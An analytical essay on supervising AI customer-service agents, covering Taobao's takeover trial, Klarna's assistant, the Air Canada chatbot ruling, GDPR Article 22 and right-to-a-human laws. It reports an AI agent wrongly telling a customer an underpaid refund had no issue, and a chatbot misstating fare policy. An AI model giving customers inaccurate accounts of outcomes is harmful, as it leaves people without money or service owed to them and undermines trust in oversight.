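In April 2025, after widespread abuse, Taobao and four other Chinese platforms announced plans to revise policies that let customers get refunds without returning the goods (Caixin Global's *E-commerce giants refund U-turn* (2025)). Merchants had complained that platforms in effect forced them to give refunds whenever a customer asked. The trial does not show that the assistant made agents more generous, but a rise in ratings doesn't rule it out.

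Ni and colleagues treat the drop in customers' photos as a sign that customers had less work to do, which is reasonable if the photos were unnecessary. But a photo of a broken item is also evidence, and an agent who asks for fewer photos may find it harder to tell an honest claim from a false one.

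## Service chats that a person takes over from an AI

In Alibaba's first trial, an AI assistant drafted messages and a human agent decided whether to send them. A few months later, Taobao reversed the roles in some chats. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by itself, talked to the customer while a worker watched and could take over.

When the AI sends its own messages, the worker has to notice failures instead of weighing advice. An agent can delete a bad draft before the customer sees it, but a chat run by the AI continues unless the worker steps in. The worker is often writing to someone else when a problem arises, and by the time they spot it, the customer has already read the bad reply. Students in Skitka's simulated cockpit were poor at noticing failures and missed about two in five of the events that their aid did not announce.

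Suppose the AI would fail in a share *f* of chats. The worker notices a share *n* of these failures and can still save a share *s* of the ones they notice. If the worker leaves the other chats alone, the share of problems solved is

1 − *f* + *f* × *n* × *s*

If the AI fails in 30% of chats, and the worker notices half of the failures and saves 60% of those, customers get a solution in 79% of chats. If the worker noticed the same half early enough to save 90% of them, customers would get a solution in 83.5% of chats.

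### What the AI agent did alone

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this arrangement. From August 15 to 31, 2024, 302 workers supervised the AI agent on the chats it was eligible to handle and answered the rest themselves. Another 345 workers answered every chat. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the trial. Only 5.8% were eligible for the AI agent, and many of these concerned payments.

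The AI agent worked out the problem from the order and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and applied one of Taobao's standard procedures. One monitoring program checked for signs of frustration, and another for requests the agent couldn't handle. Either program could hand the chat to the worker, who could also step in unprompted. A worker who took over a chat had to finish it.

In one chat, a customer had paid 653 yuan but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A worker then took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest of the money.

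The AI agent finished 3,966 of its 11,507 chats without a takeover. That is about a third of the chats it was supposed to be able to handle, and roughly 2% of all the chats these workers covered. Workers started 1,390 of the 7,541 takeovers, and the monitoring programs started the rest.

### Faster chats, lower ratings

Eligible chats were about 15% shorter when the AI agent handled them first, but customers rated them 0.41 stars lower on a five-star scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the AI agent made no material difference to whether customers got their problem solved. This conclusion is too strong, because the data are also consistent with an increase of about five points. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the increase was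 statistically significant.

To study the takeovers, the researchers matched each AI chat with one that a person had handled from the start. The matched chats had similar customers, workers and problems, and began in a similar tone.

| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Length | Rating | Customers returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 stars | No clear change |
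| Program detected a request beyond the AI | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 9% | +50% | −0.93 stars | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −0.52 stars | −3.2 points (could be chance) |

(The researchers estimated chat length on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which overstates large reductions. They give 64.6% for the first row, but the estimate corresponds to 48%.)

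Human agents therefore seem able to rescue a chat when the AI agent lacks an ability, but not when it has annoyed the customer. However, these comparisons are less reliable than the randomised one. The frustrated group consists of chats that went badly, while the chats matched with them only had to begin the same way. Some of the frustrated customers would have become angry with a person too, so the loss of 0.93 stars probably overstates the harm. The loss of 0.86 stars in the first row probably understates it, because those chats went smoothly enough that nobody stepped in, yet they were compared with a mixed group of human chats.

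Multiplying each loss by its share of chats shows that about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings came from the chats in the first row, which the AI agent finished alone. Improving how people take over chats would not help those customers, because nobody noticed that they needed a person.

Some customers may have disliked dealing with a machine. Wharton (2025), a business school's guide to chatbots, reports that people rated chatbots 8.5% lower than humans for the same service because they saw the chatbots as a way to cut costs. On Taobao's average rating of 3.57, that would be 0.3 stars, about a third of the loss. The guide still recommends letting chatbots work alone on high-volume, low-risk tasks such as refund updates, with occasional audits.

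### Giving up or arriving late

Workers who took over from the AI agent after a frustration alert sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical alert. A language model rated their messages as proactive in 44% of chats with frustration alerts and 58% of those with technical alerts. Workers responding to frustration alerts also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, but showed about as much empathy. The researchers suggest learned helplessness as an explanation, meaning that people stop trying because they believe effort makes no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that workers know how hard it is to turn a frustrated customer around.

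The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The difference is only one message, and a worker who joins late may have less left to ask. Workers accounted for 43% of the exchanges in frustrated chats and 65% in technical ones. Combined with the number of exchanges workers had, these shares imply that customers went through roughly seven exchanges with the AI agent before a frustration alert brought in a person, but only three before a technical alert. The gap in proactivity is harder to explain by late arrival alone.

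Workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier, and their customers were less dissatisfied. The earlier timing may explain this, or workers may have picked the chats they thought they could save. Alibaba could test whether timing matters by handing over a random selection of chats after two or three exchanges.

### The chats the AI could not take

In the chats that supervising workers handled from start to finish, ratings rose by 0.09 stars and length fell by about 2%. The researchers think the AI agent let workers pay more attention to these customers. Workers did spend less time away from them, but only by about six seconds per chat, or 3%. Based on the link between ratings and time in other chats in Alibaba's earlier trial, that reduction would add less than 0.01 stars, so most of the improvement remains unexplained.

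If workers did concentrate on their own chats, they may have been slower to notice trouble in the AI agent's chats. Alibaba could have specialists supervise those chats, and they might step in sooner. But the specialists would spend their days with angry customers and could lose touch with ordinary problems. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for people who do this work.

### When a fast reply looks like another bot

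The prepared-meal company that Zhang and Narayandas studied used a different handover. A chatbot tried first, and a human agent received whatever it could not solve. The agent then had AI suggestions, so one conversation might involve two AI systems, with only the first visible to the customer.

*Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that when agents had AI suggestions, customers' messages ended about 0.45 points more positive on a scale with a maximum of 2. The suggestions cut reply time by an estimated 22% on average and by about 70% for a brand-new agent. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says the suggestions were worth nearly five months of experience.

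Mood improved most among customers who started out unhappy, the kind of customer that Taobao's workers struggled to win back. In one chat, a customer wanted to cancel because of dietary restrictions, and the AI suggested that the human agent offer a low-fat plan instead. The agent wrote the replies and could use or ignore the suggestion. On Taobao, the frustrated customers had already had a long exchange with the AI agent before a person took over.

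Very fast replies could also backfire, because customers who had just left the chatbot sometimes thought they were talking to another bot. Slower replies went with better customer moods, but they may also have been more thoughtful, since the company randomised access to suggestions and not reply speed.

Agents seem to have sensed the problem. Their use of suggestions was 1.8 percentage points lower when the chatbot had just failed to understand the customer. Zhang and Narayandas could not tell whether the failure made agents trust the AI less or whether agents guessed that the customer wanted to hear from a person. They propose that companies delay the suggestions in such cases or explain that a human agent is in charge. The explanation seems better because it addresses the customer's doubt without making anyone wait.

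### Klarna's people and its AI

The Swedish payments company Klarna went much further than Taobao. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction, and cut repeat inquiries by 25%. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11.

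The figure of 700 people is plausible. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 2,600 people handling one chat at a time. If each person handled nearly four at once, 700 would be enough. Comparing two minutes with 11 is less informative, because the assistant probably resolved the easier cases. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant, found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to a person. Fortune (2025) reported that he described it as "basically a filter to get to customer support".

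In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas*). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Customers could already choose a live agent when the assistant launched, as Direct Selling News reported, so this was less of a reversal than it sounded. The new part was a pilot in which people worked remotely on schedules they chose. It began with two agents, and Siemiatkowski hoped it would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna hired through other companies (PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*).

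The Tuck School of Business says Klarna scaled down its AI system, but by November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Klarna has also maintained that customer satisfaction did not drop, which is hard to reconcile with its chief executive's remark about quality. An analyst quoted by CX Dive said customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. Average satisfaction could have held steady despite these problems if most chats were simple.

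Klarna is still giving AI more to do. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (press release, November 17, 2026) announces a personal assistant that people can use through WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna continues to use human agents in customer service, mainly for problems the AI can't settle, but the AI's share of the work seems to have grown.

### An airline and its chatbot

A chatbot can also fail without anyone noticing. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

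In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

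The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning makes it hard for companies to blame their software. The case also shows a gap in the kind of supervision Taobao used. Moffatt's question was ordinary and the answer was clear and welcome, so a program checking for frustration or unusual requests would probably not have flagged the chat. A worker could have caught the error only by reading the chat at that moment and knowing the policy.

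### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

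An organisation might try to avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When asked how it had calculated the applicant's credit score, SCHUFA gave the applicant only a general outline. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

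The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to agree to a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the agency had produced the score.

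The court did not specify how strong the reliance must be. High agreement between a lender's decisions and the scores is poor evidence of reliance on its own, because a lender that checked every file carefully might also refuse most people with low scores. A better test would be whether otherwise similar applicants get different decisions when their scores differ. Researchers measured the influence of recommendations this way in Kentucky and Virginia.

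The rule covers few ordinary service chats, because news of a late parcel rarely has a significant effect on anyone. It matters more when a chatbot refuses credit or closes an account. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A worker who has a chat open but never reads it would probably not meet that standard.

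### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame often falls on someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish writes that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to handle a sudden emergency in an aircraft that normally flew itself. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

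The legal cases here only partly fit Elish's account. Air Canada tried to put responsibility on its chatbot and on a customer who had not read the linked page, and SCHUFA tried to put it on the bank. Both were trying to shift responsibility for systems they had built or run, as Elish would expect, but both failed. The person nearest the system does not always take the blame either, since in Kentucky a recommendation may have shielded judges from it when they were lenient.

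Her argument fits Taobao's workers better. A worker who takes over from the AI agent after seven bad exchanges has to deal with an angry customer, who gives one rating for the whole chat. The researchers counted these ratings in the worker's daily average. If a company based pay on that average, workers would be held responsible for conversations they only partly controlled.

At Taobao's level of automation, a drop of 0.41 stars in 5.8% of chats would lower a worker's average rating by only about 0.02 stars, which the gain in other chats more than offsets. If two-thirds of chats went to the AI first, as at Klarna, the same drop would lower the average by about 0.27 stars. Rulings like the one against Air Canada protect the customer, but they don't stop a company from marking down the worker. Companies could avoid this by rating the AI's and the worker's parts of the chat separately.

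### The right to ask for a person

Several recent laws let the customer start the handover. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 covers large firms and providers of basic services, among others, and bars them from relying only on automated systems. Customers who phone can ask for a person, and companies should answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. The law gave companies a year to adapt.

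EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, due to apply from June 19, 2026, cover chatbots. A consumer using an online tool can ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. New consumer credit rules, due to apply from November 20, 2026, add a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness. These credit rules also cover many "buy now, pay later" loans, Klarna's best-known product. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI and transfer customers to a human agent on request.

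At least for service chats, most of which fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, these rights are more practical than the Act's duty to provide competent oversight. Customers often realize that a chat is going wrong before a monitoring program flags it or a busy worker notices. If they can switch to a person after the second bad reply, that person has a better chance of helping. But the right to switch would not have helped Moffatt, who had no reason to doubt the answer. It also does little good if the person who takes over has no more power than the AI to fix the problem, as with the meal company's recurring delivery faults.
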